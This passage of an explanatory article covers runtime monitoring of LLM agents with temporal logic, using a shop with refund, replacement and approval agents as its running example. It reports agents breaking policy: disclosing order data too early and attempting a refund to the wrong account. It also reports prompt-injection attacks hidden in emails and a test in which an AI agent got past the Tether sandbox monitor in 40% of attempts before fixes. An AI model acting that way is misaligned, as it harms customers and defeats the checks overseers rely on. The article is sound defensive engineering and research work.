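# Checking temporal rules at runtime in multi-agent systems: how an orchestrator writes, monitors and enforces them

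## Agents, orchestrators and the idea of checking a run as it happens

Runtime verification is the practice of checking a program against a written requirement while the program runs. A second program, the *monitor*, reads each step as it occurs and reports one of three verdicts: kept, broken or undecided. Engineers have used the technique on ordinary software since about 2000. In 2025 and 2026 researchers applied it to AI *agents*, which are programs, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that choose actions and carry them out through tools. Runtime verification suits requirements about the order and combination of actions, and these requirements become pressing once several agents work on the same job.

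### A shop with three agents

An online shop might use a refund agent to pay customers back, a replacement agent to send out second copies of items, and an approval agent to read cases and grant or deny permission for refunds. None of them touches the payment system or the warehouse directly. To pay back order 17, the refund agent writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as refund(order 17, €60). The *orchestrator*, a piece of ordinary software, then runs the call or refuses it. It also assigns the cases and passes messages between the agents. Unlike the agents, the orchestrator does what its code specifies, and anyone can read that code.

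An agent works in a loop. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the loop into three components: a language model that reads and writes text, a runtime that finds the tool call in the model's text, and a tool runner that executes the call. The runtime then adds the tool's output to the text that the model reads next, and the loop starts again. In the shop, the orchestrator is both the runtime and the tool runner for all three agents. Nothing in the loop fixes the order of the calls in advance.

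A customer finds that the kettle in order 17 arrived cracked. She fills in the returns form, hears nothing for an hour, and writes to the chat as well. The form goes to the refund agent and the chat message to the replacement agent. The refund agent, with approval, proposes to pay back €60. The orchestrator confirms that the order exists, that she paid €60, and that the money will go to the card she used. The replacement agent then proposes to send a new kettle, and the orchestrator confirms that one is in stock and that the address matches. Because every check passes, the customer gets both a refund and a new kettle.

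Making either check stricter won't help as long as it looks only at the current call. The replacement tool could look up order 17 in the database and refuse if it finds a refund, but the check would then depend on a record of earlier events, which makes it a monitor written by hand into one tool. The refund tool would need the reverse check, and adding a store-credit tool later would require more such checks. The lookup would also miss a refund that the orchestrator has permitted but the database doesn't yet show.

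The problem arises with a single agent too. Kamath and colleagues worked with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, in which one policy tells the agent to confirm who the user is before doing anything else. In one case, an agent guarded by DynaGuard, which itself relies on a language model, fetched and disclosed the details of an order before it had identified the user. Fetching the details was a valid call, but it came too early. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the refund policy in its prompt, tried to send a refund to a PayPal account although the customer had paid by credit card. This second violation doesn't seem to require reasoning about sequences, although Kamath and colleagues classify it that way, because their own rule for it compares the proposed payment method with the one on the order, which is a check of one call against the current state.

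*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) offers a usable test for deciding which component should enforce a requirement. A requirement is local if all the state it concerns belongs to one worker, and cross-cutting if it involves the state of at least two, as a shared budget of 100,000 dollars does. A worker can enforce its own local requirements, while the coordinator enforces the cross-cutting ones. By that test, the refund agent's side can enforce the limit on the refund amount. The orchestrator should enforce the ban on refunding and replacing the same order, because it is the only component that sees both calls.

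### Events, traces and rules

An *event* is one recorded step: a proposed call, a permission, a result or a message. The *trace* is the sequence of events recorded so far in one run. For order 17 it might look like this:

1. The approval agent approves the refund.
2. The refund agent proposes to pay back €60.
3. The orchestrator permits the call.
4. The payment system confirms the refund.
5. The replacement agent proposes to send a new kettle.

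A record of a run needs to include the agent's steps as well as the outcome. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents two runs in which an agent gives the same correct answer to a question about a codebase. Only the trace shows that the agent searched and read the files in one run and answered from memory in the other.

An *atomic proposition* is a yes-or-no fact about one event. For order 17, let *refund* be true of an event that records a completed refund, and *replace* of one that records a dispatched replacement. Let *approve*, *revoke* and *notify* stand for an approval, its withdrawal and a message to the customer about the refund. In the trace above, *refund* is true only of event 4. Event 2 doesn't count because it is only an attempt. Ferrando (2026) insists on this distinction in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, because a rejected request belongs in the audit history but has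 had no effect.

A *rule* is a requirement on traces, written as a formula that a monitor can check. An *invariant* is a rule that must hold at every step of the run, for example "Order 17 has not been both refunded and replaced."

It is also a *safety property*, meaning that every violation is already certain after some finite number of steps. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a paper of 2000 on security monitors, gives the exact condition, following Leslie Lamport. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, σ any run, σ[..i] its first i steps, and τ any continuation. Then Γ is a safety property if and only if, for every σ,

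σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Every bad run has a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable. For order 17, that point is the event that completes the second of the two actions. A courier might still intercept the parcel, but both events stay in the trace permanently.

An *obligation* is a requirement that something be done later, such as notifying the customer after a refund. If the trace holds a refund and no message, nobody can call the rule broken yet, because the message may be the next event. Elkoussy and Perez have a rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation. Their checker cannot refute it before the run ends, so they leave it to the scoring of completed traces. Adding a deadline, as in "notify the customer within 24 hours", gives the rule a definite moment of failure and so makes it a safety property. Schneider shows the same for access to a resource, where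 "nobody waits forever" becomes a safety property if it is changed to "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum".

### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines atomic propositions and the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") with operators that refer to other steps of the run. Four of these operators look forward, and the last three in the table look back. Those three suit a program that has only the trace so far.

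| Operator | Plain reading | Example for order 17 |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬*revoke*: from now on, nobody withdraws an approval |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F *notify*: sooner or later the customer gets the message |
| X p (next) | there is a next step, and p holds there | X *notify*: the very next event is the message |
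| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬*refund* U *approve*: no refund comes before the approval, and the approval does come |
| Y p (previous) | there was a previous step, and p held there | Y *approve*: the event just before this one was the approval |
| O p (once) | p holds now or held at some earlier step | O *refund*: a refund has happened by now |
| p S q (since) | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every step after that | ¬*revoke* S *approve*: someone approved the refund, and nobody has withdrawn the approval |

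With these the shop can write its three main requirements:

- G ¬(O *refund* ∧ O *replace*): never both refund and replace.
- G(*refund* → (¬*revoke* S *approve*)): refund only under an approval that still stands.
- G(*refund* → F *notify*): after every refund, tell the customer.

The first formula needs both of its O's, which are easy to leave out. Without them, G ¬(*refund* ∧ *replace*) forbids only a single event that is both a refund and a replacement. No such event ever occurs, so every run would pass, including the one with the kettle. With the O's, the orchestrator can test event 5 before anything leaves the warehouse. It adds the replacement to the trace as if it had happened, finds both halves of the conjunction true, and refuses the call.

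The second formula could use U instead, as in the table, but then an order that nobody ever approves or refunds would break the rule, because U requires the approval to happen eventually. Looking back from the refund avoids this. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, uses S in the same way for coding agents, where one agent may merge a patch only if the tests have passed and it knows of no failure since. O needs no separate definition, because O p is the same as "true S p".

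### Testing, model checking and runtime verification

The shop could use these formulas in three ways. In *testing*, its staff make up, say, 200 complaints, let the agents handle them and inspect the traces, so they learn only about those 200 runs. In *model checking*, someone writes a model, which is a mathematical description of every state the shop can be in and every step it can take, and a tool examines all runs of that model. In *runtime verification*, the shop checks the one run that is happening, such as the handling of a customer's complaint about a kettle.

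*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, uses sets to explain how runtime verification differs from model checking. A formula φ defines a set L(φ) of valid executions. A model checker must determine whether all executions of the system are in L(φ), whereas a monitor checks only whether a single execution w is. For most logics, the second problem is far easier.

They also call runtime verification "lightweight" because the check requires little. A monitor needs no model of the system, so it works on a black box, and it usually has to remember only a small amount of history. A model checker, by contrast, often faces more states than it can explore. The monitor still checks the observed run strictly, but, as with testing, runs without violations don't prove that later runs will have none.

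Runtime verification also resembles testing in that many test set-ups include an *oracle*, a program that watches the output and judges it. But testers usually write the oracle directly and choose the inputs, whereas in runtime verification a tool generates the monitor from the formula and the customers supply the inputs. The same monitor can also read a recorded trace, which Bauer and colleagues call offline monitoring. This helps with audits, but it happens too late to stop the kettle from being shipped.

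Model checking can also be useful for agents. According to *Soteria* (2026), VeriPlan checks a schedule written by a language model against LTL formulas, but the schedule is a flat list of steps and nothing monitors its execution. *Soteria* adds branching plans and runtime enforcement. *Agentproof* (2026) checks the workflow graph, which shows which steps may follow each other, and combines this with monitors for safety properties only. All 15 practical policies in its evaluation fit that restriction, which is encouraging for keeping monitors simple, although 15 policies are a small sample.

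None of this provides a model of the refund agent itself. An accurate model would have to let the agent propose any call at any moment, because nobody can rule any call out. A model checker would then quickly find the run with both the refund and the replacement, and the shop would learn that it needs a check at runtime.

### From program proofs to unpredictable agents

Temporal logic entered computing as a tool for proofs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to show in advance that programs were correct, especially concurrent ones. He reduced the existing notions of correctness to two: invariance, a property that holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, the guarantee that one situation will eventually follow another. His standard example was an operating system. Like the shop's orchestrator, it is not supposed to halt, so its correctness depends on how it answers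 each request rather than on a final result.

One of Pnueli's invariants is mutual exclusion, which forbids two programs from being in their critical sections at the same time. The shop's first rule is similar but stricter, because mutual exclusion lets the two programs take turns and the shop wants to prevent a refund followed by a replacement.

Pnueli treated an execution as a sequence of states, and *Verification of Concurrent Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1981) introduced temporal logic as a tool for reasoning about such sequences. A trace is also a sequence, so formulas used in proofs could be used in monitors too. Schneider studied monitors that halt a program when it is about to break a security policy, and found that they can enforce only safety properties. His example policy forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read",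 and the second has no transition for a send, so the monitor rejects any run that tries to send a message after reading a file. The name "runtime verification" comes from a 2001 workshop, around the time Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, were checking Java programs against temporal formulas. Researchers on multi-agent systems also built monitors for interaction protocols, which specify who may send which messages and in what order, before language models came into the field.

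Language models gave runtime checking a new use because reading the code is no longer a workable alternative. In ordinary software, a programmer can often see from the code that the refund branch excludes the replacement branch, but an agent has no such branch to read. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking and information integrity, judges static verification of a whole system currently impractical once the pipeline contains a language model, and recommends runtime verification as a complement to other assurance, not a replacement for it. Ferrando adds that the underlying difficulties also occur in conventional software. Agents differ in that a model picks both the action and its arguments during the run. A monitor can cope with that because it needs only the trace and the call that has just arrived, and never has to predict the next call.

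Much of the early work did not check whole traces, though. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that most defences in use test individual calls, and names AgentSpec, Progent and GuardAgent. Sources differ somewhat on AgentSpec, a language for writing such tests. Elkoussy and Perez class its rules as per-step, while Kamath and colleagues say that systems of its kind check the sequence of actions so far, on a best-effort basis. *VIGIL* (2026) describes its monitor as extending Schneider's from single actions to policies over the whole trace.

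Fewer systems deal with several agents at once. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (February 2026) claims to present, "as far as we are aware", the first framework for runtime verification of multi-agent systems in which a decision about one agent can depend on what another has done, as in the case of order 17. In May 2026, Bollig published his logic for a harder version of the problem, in which each agent knows only its own steps and what has reached it through messages.

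## Deciding where to check and what to record

Before the shop can check a rule, it has to decide which component will check it. The distinction between local and cross-cutting requirements comes from Aaron Sterling's *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, which also gives a procedure for sorting rules into the two types and describes an architecture, Agentic Redux, for enforcing them.

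### Which rules need a common view

The procedure begins with a rule's *state footprint*, which is every piece of state the rule refers to. Each worker also has a footprint, which is everything it must read or write to do its job. A local rule's footprint fits inside one worker's footprint, while a cross-cutting rule's footprint overlaps those of at least two workers.

In Sterling's example of the shared 100,000-dollar budget, agent A can spend 45,000 dollars or nothing, and agent B can spend 60,000 or nothing. Either purchase alone fits the budget, so an agent that knows only its own spending has no reason to hold back. If both agents buy, they spend 105,000. Database researchers call this kind of failure *write skew*.

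In Agentic Redux, the agents can only propose changes. A *meta-agent*, which despite its name is a plain checklist of invariants, checks each proposal against the global state, and only the meta-agent can change that state. It adds one entry to an append-only log for every decision, with the reason for each refusal. Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose. If an invariant doesn't match the real policy, the meta-agent will still enforce it.

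The shop's orchestrator does the meta-agent's job. Four of the shop's rules sort like this:

| Rule | State it refers to | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A refund never exceeds the price paid | the order's price and refunds | local to the refund agent |
| Never both refund and replace | refunds and replacements | cross-cutting |
| Refund only under an approval that still stands | approvals and refunds | cross-cutting |
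| After every refund, tell the customer | refunds and messages | local if only the refund agent sends these messages, otherwise cross-cutting |

When agents' footprints overlap, a rule can fit the definitions of both local and cross-cutting. Suppose the replacement agent may also read the refund records. The ban on issuing both a refund and a replacement then lies entirely inside that agent's footprint, so the rule is technically local. But the refund agent can still issue a refund just after the replacement agent has checked the records. It's safer to treat a rule as cross-cutting whenever more than one agent can change the state it refers to.

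The common view also has to be current. Sterling built the architecture for medical billing in Arizona, where the number of detailed drug tests that a public health programme covers depends on how long a patient has been abstinent. A patient with more than 90 days' abstinence may have three such tests in 90 days. He takes one on 23 March. On 26 March a quick screening test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a second detailed test to confirm the result. The positive screening moves him to a tier that allows one detailed test every seven days, so the programme won't pay for the second test, which comes three days after the first. A billing agent that still has the old tier would wrongly treat that test as covered.

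### Inside the agent, at a gateway or in the operating system

A check inside an agent's own program can use everything the program holds, including the model's draft text and values that never appear in a tool call. But it has no access to what other agents have done unless someone sends it that information, and it's easily lost when a developer rewrites the agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS) places its check outside the agent's program, partly for organisational reasons. According to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), this lets security and compliance staff change the rules without touching the agent's code.

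AWS uses a *tool gateway*, a program that intercepts the calls between agents and tools. This is a good place to check because, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out, an agent's reasoning has outside effects only through the tool calls that result. In the shop, the gateway is part of the orchestrator, and all three agents' calls pass through it.

A gateway works well when the name and arguments of a call determine its effect. With refund(order 17, €60) they do. If an agent may call run_script(report.py), the gateway can record that the script ran, but not that the script opened the customer file and sent it to an outside server. (Actions that bypass the gateway altogether are a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

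*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) handles scripts by checking commands at the operating-system level. It runs each proposed command in a disposable layer over the file system and records the command's *system calls*, the requests through which a program opens files or sends data, while a local proxy holds outgoing network traffic. From these calls, Tether infers a sequence of actions, using a set of eleven that includes read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

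In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, then runs the same upload command again. A monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second. Tether does this by giving every file a sensitivity label and passing the label on with each copy, so one rule against uploading sensitive files covers the case however many temporary files the data passes through.

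Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes alongside a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks but also stopped 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave Auto Mode the same policy as Tether, written as text, it stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs and caught 89.2% of the attacks.

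The perfect score covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and had a meaning that Tether can model. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require a model to read the content, because an agent that writes malicious code into a file it may edit breaks no rule about files. The researchers also refined their policy against benchmark traces, so a new set of tasks would probably produce more false alarms. Of the 74 false alarms, 17 are inherent in the method, because they arose from commands such as a recursive text search, which opens every file it passes, including secret ones. The inference from system calls also had gaps at first, such as in the handling of hard links (second names for the same file). An AI agent told to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts before the researchers fixed these gaps and in none afterwards.

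The operating system is the wrong level for checking the refund on order 17, because the refund reaches it as an encrypted request to a payment company. Tether currently decrypts such traffic only for simulated servers and doesn't model database queries, so it could detect that the refund agent's process had contacted the payment company, but not which order the agent had refunded. Sistla and colleagues leave the case of agents that start other agents to future work.

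They criticise gateway-style tools in turn. Cedar, AWS's policy language, and OpenShell, a sandbox from NVIDIA, judge each action separately. Dogwood, a temporal extension of Cedar, keeps a history of events but no labels on files, even inside AWS's sandbox Strands Box, so its policies can track data only through a fixed number of copies. This limit matters a great deal for an agent with a command line, but little for the shop's ban, which relates two named tool calls and involves no copying of data. The shop should check its rules at the gateway, and add a sandbox if it ever lets an agent run scripts.

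### What AWS offers

AWS has been extending its gateway in this direction. Policy in AgentCore, generally available since March 2026, translates plain-language rules into Cedar and evaluates each request before the tool runs. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, Dogwood adds rate limits, time windows, prerequisite steps and escalation triggers.

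AWS announced Greenlight at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) lists it as a public preview, and Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how it works. Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations until a team allows them. A language model drafts rules from material the team selects, such as procedures, runbooks and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to derive conclusions from the rules, then flags conflicting rules and checks for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. The approved rules go to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, both outside the agent's own software.

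ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claimed at the launch that the logic makes it impossible for an agent to break a specified rule. At best, that is true of the rule as someone has formalised it and of the calls that reach the check, and the rule itself may still be wrong. Greenlight also infers rules from what agents have done before. If the shop's logs include customers who received both a refund and a new kettle, an inferred rule might well allow the combination, and a person would have to notice this during the review.

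Help Net Security reports that support for multi-agent systems is only planned. For now, a shop with three agents would probably have to build the shared record itself.

### Turning events into yes-or-no facts

A monitor works with atomic propositions such as *refund*, but the gateway receives structured data, so someone has to define when an event makes a proposition true.

The easiest definitions use the name of the tool. In *Agentproof*, an event may have a tool name, an action type, a decision and a set of tags, and a proposition matches one of these, for instance "the tool is delete_account". Including the tool's arguments makes the definitions more precise, and many rules have to compare arguments across steps. For example, an approval should be for the same order that the agent is now trying to refund. *Sapien* (2026) therefore uses a policy language that can store a value from one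 tool call or its result and compare it with a value in a later call.

A rule that decides whether a call may run can't depend on what the call will return. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, a call's result field stays empty until the tool returns, and the result then fills that field instead of creating a new entry. The operator X therefore means "at the agent's next action". In the shop's trace, the payment system's confirmation is a separate event, so X can also refer to a result. Either convention works, but whoever writes the rules must know which one applies, because "the very next event is the message" can be true under one and false under the other.

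Counters and identities should come from the orchestrator. An agent that has lost track of its retries can't reliably report that this is its first refund today, and an agent that an attacker has misled might give a false name. The orchestrator knows which connection a call came through and can count the confirmed refunds in its own record. *LEANGUARD* (2026) similarly limits its predicates to the proposed tool and its arguments, facts from the environment, the user or resource concerned, and structured information from the history. Text in a tool's output doesn't count as evidence, so *approve* stays false even if the customer's chat message contains the words "refund approved by the manager".

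Some requirements concern free text. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a service agent that must greet each customer warmly and state its identification number before going on. No field in a tool call records whether a greeting was warm. In the paper's system, TRAC, a language model called the *labeller* reads the conversation so far and lists the propositions that are now true. A conventional monitor then uses these labels to determine whether the run has satisfied the LTL formula, violated it or done neither so far.

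The alternative is to show a language model the whole conversation and ask whether the agent broke the rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two and found that TRAC with a small model as labeller did at least as well as the largest models acting as judges. In controlled tests, the models' reasoning about time became markedly less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. These results fit a design in which the language model labels individual messages and the monitor tracks their order. Language models are good at deciding whether a greeting is warm, but the monitor should keep the record of whether that greeting came before the identification number over 200 messages.

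The verdict still depends on the labels. If the labeller mistakes a curt greeting for a warm one, the monitor will reach the wrong verdict even though its logic is correct. *Sapien* reduces this risk by using a model only for conditions that people have written in natural language and evaluating the rest with ordinary code. The shop can go further and avoid natural-language conditions. For *notify*, it can have agents send the refund notice through a fixed template and check the template's name, which is cheaper and more reliable than having a model read every outgoing message and judge whether it contains the notice.

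### What happens when the record is thin

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Nikolaos Kekatos and colleagues tested how well temporal rules work on the records that AI security researchers already publish. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can handle data and time limits, without running any agents themselves. One set of runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads. Another was STAC, a collection of 483 attack chains in which calls that look harmless individually lead to a harmful last step.

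They wrote five generic rules. Each names one class of risky action and requires an approval, consent or confirmation earlier in the trace:

- deleting, cancelling or otherwise destroying something;
- switching off a protection;
- committing money;
- sending data outside;
- operating a device or changing a setting.

A script assigned tools to these classes by matching keywords in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer", and identified approvals the same way.

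The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). VeriMon, a version of the monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347. So did DejaVu, which other researchers built on a different method. On AgentDojo runs with the model GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules like these can select runs for a person to review but shouldn't block anything.

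The monitors agreed with each other, which suggests that the logic worked as intended. The problem was that the recordings contained almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs has one, so the rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" became "no transfer", and a list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts. False alarms were so frequent because legitimate jobs also move money and send email. A better parser wouldn't have found more approvals, because the user sends only one message in each AgentDojo run, at the start, before there is any proposal to approve. STAC has more turns, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

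As a control, the researchers counted approvals in the 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before a change. So approvals do appear in traces if the process allows for them. The shop has an approval agent, which gives it an advantage over all these benchmarks, provided the agent grants approval through a tool call rather than just writing "go ahead" in a message.

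AgentDojo, STAC and the study's third collection, R-Judge, have no real timestamps either, so the researchers had to invent logs to test rules with time limits. In one log, consent is valid for 24 hours. MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for the same export at 48 hours. This shows that the logic can express such a rule, but invented logs can't show how often agents would break it.

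The banking part of AgentDojo shows how recording one more field can help. Two runs can make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In one, the agent pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, while in the other it pays an account that appears only in the text of an attacker's email. The generic financial rule can't distinguish these runs, so the researchers replaced it with a payee rule, which raises an alarm only if the recipient has never appeared in a recipient or sender field of earlier account data.

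| Rules applied to banking runs | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five generic rules | 97.4% | 79.2% (19 of 24) |
| Financial rule alone | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Payee rule | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

The payee rule removed almost half of the financial rule's false alarms and lost about nine percentage points of detection. With only 25 benign runs, the drop in false alarms could be luck, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 benign banking runs from all the models that AgentDojo covers. The payee rule cleared 75 runs that the financial rule had flagged and added no new false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 24% is still far too high for a gate. Any rule of this type also relies on the record of where a value came from, and that record must be protected against tampering.

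Two mistakes in the keyword lists had a large effect. The researchers had included "ack" (for "acknowledge") as a sign of approval. But "ack" is also part of "slack", so the script counted 595 calls to tools such as invite_user_to_slack as approvals, and each one disabled all the rules for the rest of its run. The list of financial keywords included "transaction", so looking up recent transactions counted as a payment. Correcting both mistakes raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the benign rate from 31.7% to 29.3%. In the Slack part of the benchmark, detection rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

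Even the corrected list matched a person's classification exactly for only 47 of 54 tools. The shop shouldn't guess from tool names. It has perhaps a dozen tools, so it can keep a handwritten table that maps each one to its propositions, and have the orchestrator refuse any tool that isn't in the table.

For future benchmarks, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event carry twelve fields: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain. The trust domain shows, for example, whether text came from the bank's own system or from an incoming email. They argue that recording all this takes little effort because the software around the agent has the information when it calls the tool. The state after a call, however, can be recorded only once the call has run.

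### The record for order 17

The twelve fields are a good start for the shop, but they don't distinguish a proposed refund from a completed one or include the amount. The shop needs five more fields: position, kind, outcome, call and amount. Here is the full record of event 4, in which the payment system confirms the refund.

| Field | Value in event 4 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 4 | gives the order of events, even if two have the same time |
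| Time | 14:07:31 | deadlines, such as notifying the customer within 24 hours |
| Kind | result | separates this event from the proposal (event 2) and the permission (event 3) |
| Outcome | confirmed | confirmed, failed or unknown |
| Call | 208 | links events 2, 3 and 4 |
| Actor | refund agent | who made the call, as the orchestrator knows it from the connection |
| Tool | refund | the main basis for the propositions |
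| Action | compensation in money | lets a rule cover a store-credit tool that the shop adds later |
| Object | order 17 | brings together everything that happens to the order |
| Amount | €60 | comparison with the approval and the price |
| Recipient | the card used for the purchase | detects a payment to a different account |
| Source | order database | where the recipient's details came from |
| Trust domain | the shop's own systems | separates these details from anything the customer typed |
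| Approval | 31 | points to the approval for this order and this amount |
| Session | the returns-form case | tells staff where the request came from |
| State before | €60 paid, €0 refunded | lets an auditor verify the decision later |
| State after | €60 paid, €60 refunded | the same, and the starting point for the next check |

The outcome needs its third value because payment systems sometimes don't answer. The money may or may not have gone out, so an agent that simply tries again may pay twice. *LEANGUARD* gives this case as a reason for rules that depend on the history, such as a rule that allows an action at most once, even if the agent repeats it after an uncertain response. Until someone finds out what happened, the orchestrator should treat a refund with an unknown outcome as if it had gone through. Permitted calls that are still running need similar caution, and reservations will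 deal with them.

When a monitor groups events into traces, the object they concern matters more than the session. The form and the chat message about the cracked kettle gave the shop two cases for one order. A monitor that grouped events by session would put the refund in one trace and the replacement in another, and would detect no violation in either. The orchestrator must therefore group events by order number, which it should take from the argument of the tool call after checking that the order exists.

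The orchestrator can evaluate the five propositions from this record without a language model. *Refund* is true of an event if its kind is "result", its tool is the refund tool and its outcome is "confirmed". *Replace* has the same conditions, except that the tool is the one that dispatches replacements and the warehouse confirms the outcome. *Approve* and *revoke* are true of confirmed results from the approval agent's tools for granting and withdrawing approval, respectively. *Notify* is true when the mail system confirms that it has sent the refund template for this order. To test a proposed call, the orchestrator provisionally sets the kind to "result" and the outcome to "confirmed".

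## Writing the rules in temporal logic

The shop's staff all agree that the agents must never both refund and replace an order, but they may not agree on what this means. The English sentence doesn't specify whether a customer can still get her €60 back if the warehouse recalls the new kettle before it reaches her, so whoever writes the rule as a formula has to decide.

### Four readings of "never both"

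Each proposition now takes an order as its argument, so *refund*(o) is true of an event that records a completed refund of order o. Some readings also depend on when an action begins and whether someone has undone it. Let *start_refund*(o) be true when the orchestrator permits a refund of o, *end_refund*(o) when the payment system reports that the refund has gone through or failed, and *cancel_refund*(o) when it confirms that it has reversed a completed refund. Replacements have the same three propositions, except that the warehouse reports the events. A result with an unknown outcome doesn't count as the end of a refund or replacement.

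| Reading | Formula | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Same instant | G ¬(*refund*(o) ∧ *replace*(o)) | a single event that is both |
| Whole run | G(*refund*(o) → ¬O *replace*(o)) | a refund at any time after a replacement |
| Overlap | G(*start_refund*(o) → ¬(¬*end_replace*(o) S *start_replace*(o))) | starting a refund while a replacement is in progress |
| Cancellation | G(*refund*(o) → ¬(¬*cancel_replace*(o) S *replace*(o))) | a refund after a replacement that nobody has cancelled |

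All of these formulas except the same-instant one cover only cases where the refund comes second. Each of those needs a counterpart with refunds and replacements swapped, or the agents can break the requirement by issuing the refund first.

If the trace holds one action per step, as in the kettle example, the same-instant formula can never fail. Writing it is an easy mistake to make because it looks like the usual formula for mutual exclusion between two programs. The propositions in the mutual exclusion formula describe states, such as "program 1 is in its critical section", which last for many steps and so can overlap, whereas a completed refund is an event that takes up one step.

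The whole-run formula and its partner accept exactly the same runs as the shop's original rule, G ¬(O *refund* ∧ O *replace*). The pair is easier to use at a gate, the point where the orchestrator checks a call before running it. If a manager overrides the gate and order 17 ends up with both a refund and a replacement, the condition inside the original G is false from then on, so a gate that tests this condition would refuse even an apology to the customer. The pair applies only when someone proposes another refund or replacement.

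The overlap and cancellation formulas have the same form. ¬q S p means that p has happened and no q has followed, so p is still open. ¬(¬q S p) means that no p is open.

The following run separates the four readings. The monitor only observes, and the orchestrator refuses nothing.

| Event | What happens to order 17 | True propositions | Reading broken for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator permits a replacement | *start_replace* | |
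| 2 | The orchestrator permits a refund | *start_refund* | overlap |
| 3 | The warehouse confirms that the kettle has left | *replace*, *end_replace* | |
| 4 | The warehouse confirms that it has recalled the parcel | *cancel_replace* | |
| 5 | The payment system confirms the refund | *refund*, *end_refund* | whole run |
| 6 | The orchestrator permits another replacement | *start_replace* | |
| 7 | The warehouse confirms that the second kettle has left | *replace*, *end_replace* | cancellation |

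No event breaks the same-instant reading. The whole-run reading is stricter than the cancellation reading, because any run that breaks the cancellation reading also breaks the whole-run reading. The overlap reading is neither stricter nor looser than either of these. If the run had stopped after event 4, it would have broken only the overlap reading. If the refund had finished before anyone permitted a replacement, as in the original story of the kettle, the run would have broken the other two but not the overlap reading. A shop could reasonably want the overlap rule as well as one of the others.

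Both formulas with S have a flaw if the same order can have two replacements. Suppose two replacements start and one ends. After the latest start there is now an end, so ¬*end_replace* S *start_replace* is false, and the formula treats the order as free although one kettle is still on its way out. The remedy is to match each end to its own start by the call number c, which the record already holds:

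G(*start_refund*(o) → ¬∃c(¬*end_replace*(o, c) S *start_replace*(o, c)))

The cancellation formula needs the same change.

Choosing between the whole-run and cancellation readings is a business decision. Under the whole-run reading, a customer whose replacement gets lost in the post can't get a refund unless a person steps in. The cancellation reading avoids this, but only if the warehouse can confirm that it has the parcel back. A recall request isn't enough, because the courier may deliver the parcel anyway. The shop can't yet get that confirmation reliably, so it keeps the whole-run reading.

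### Approval of this order

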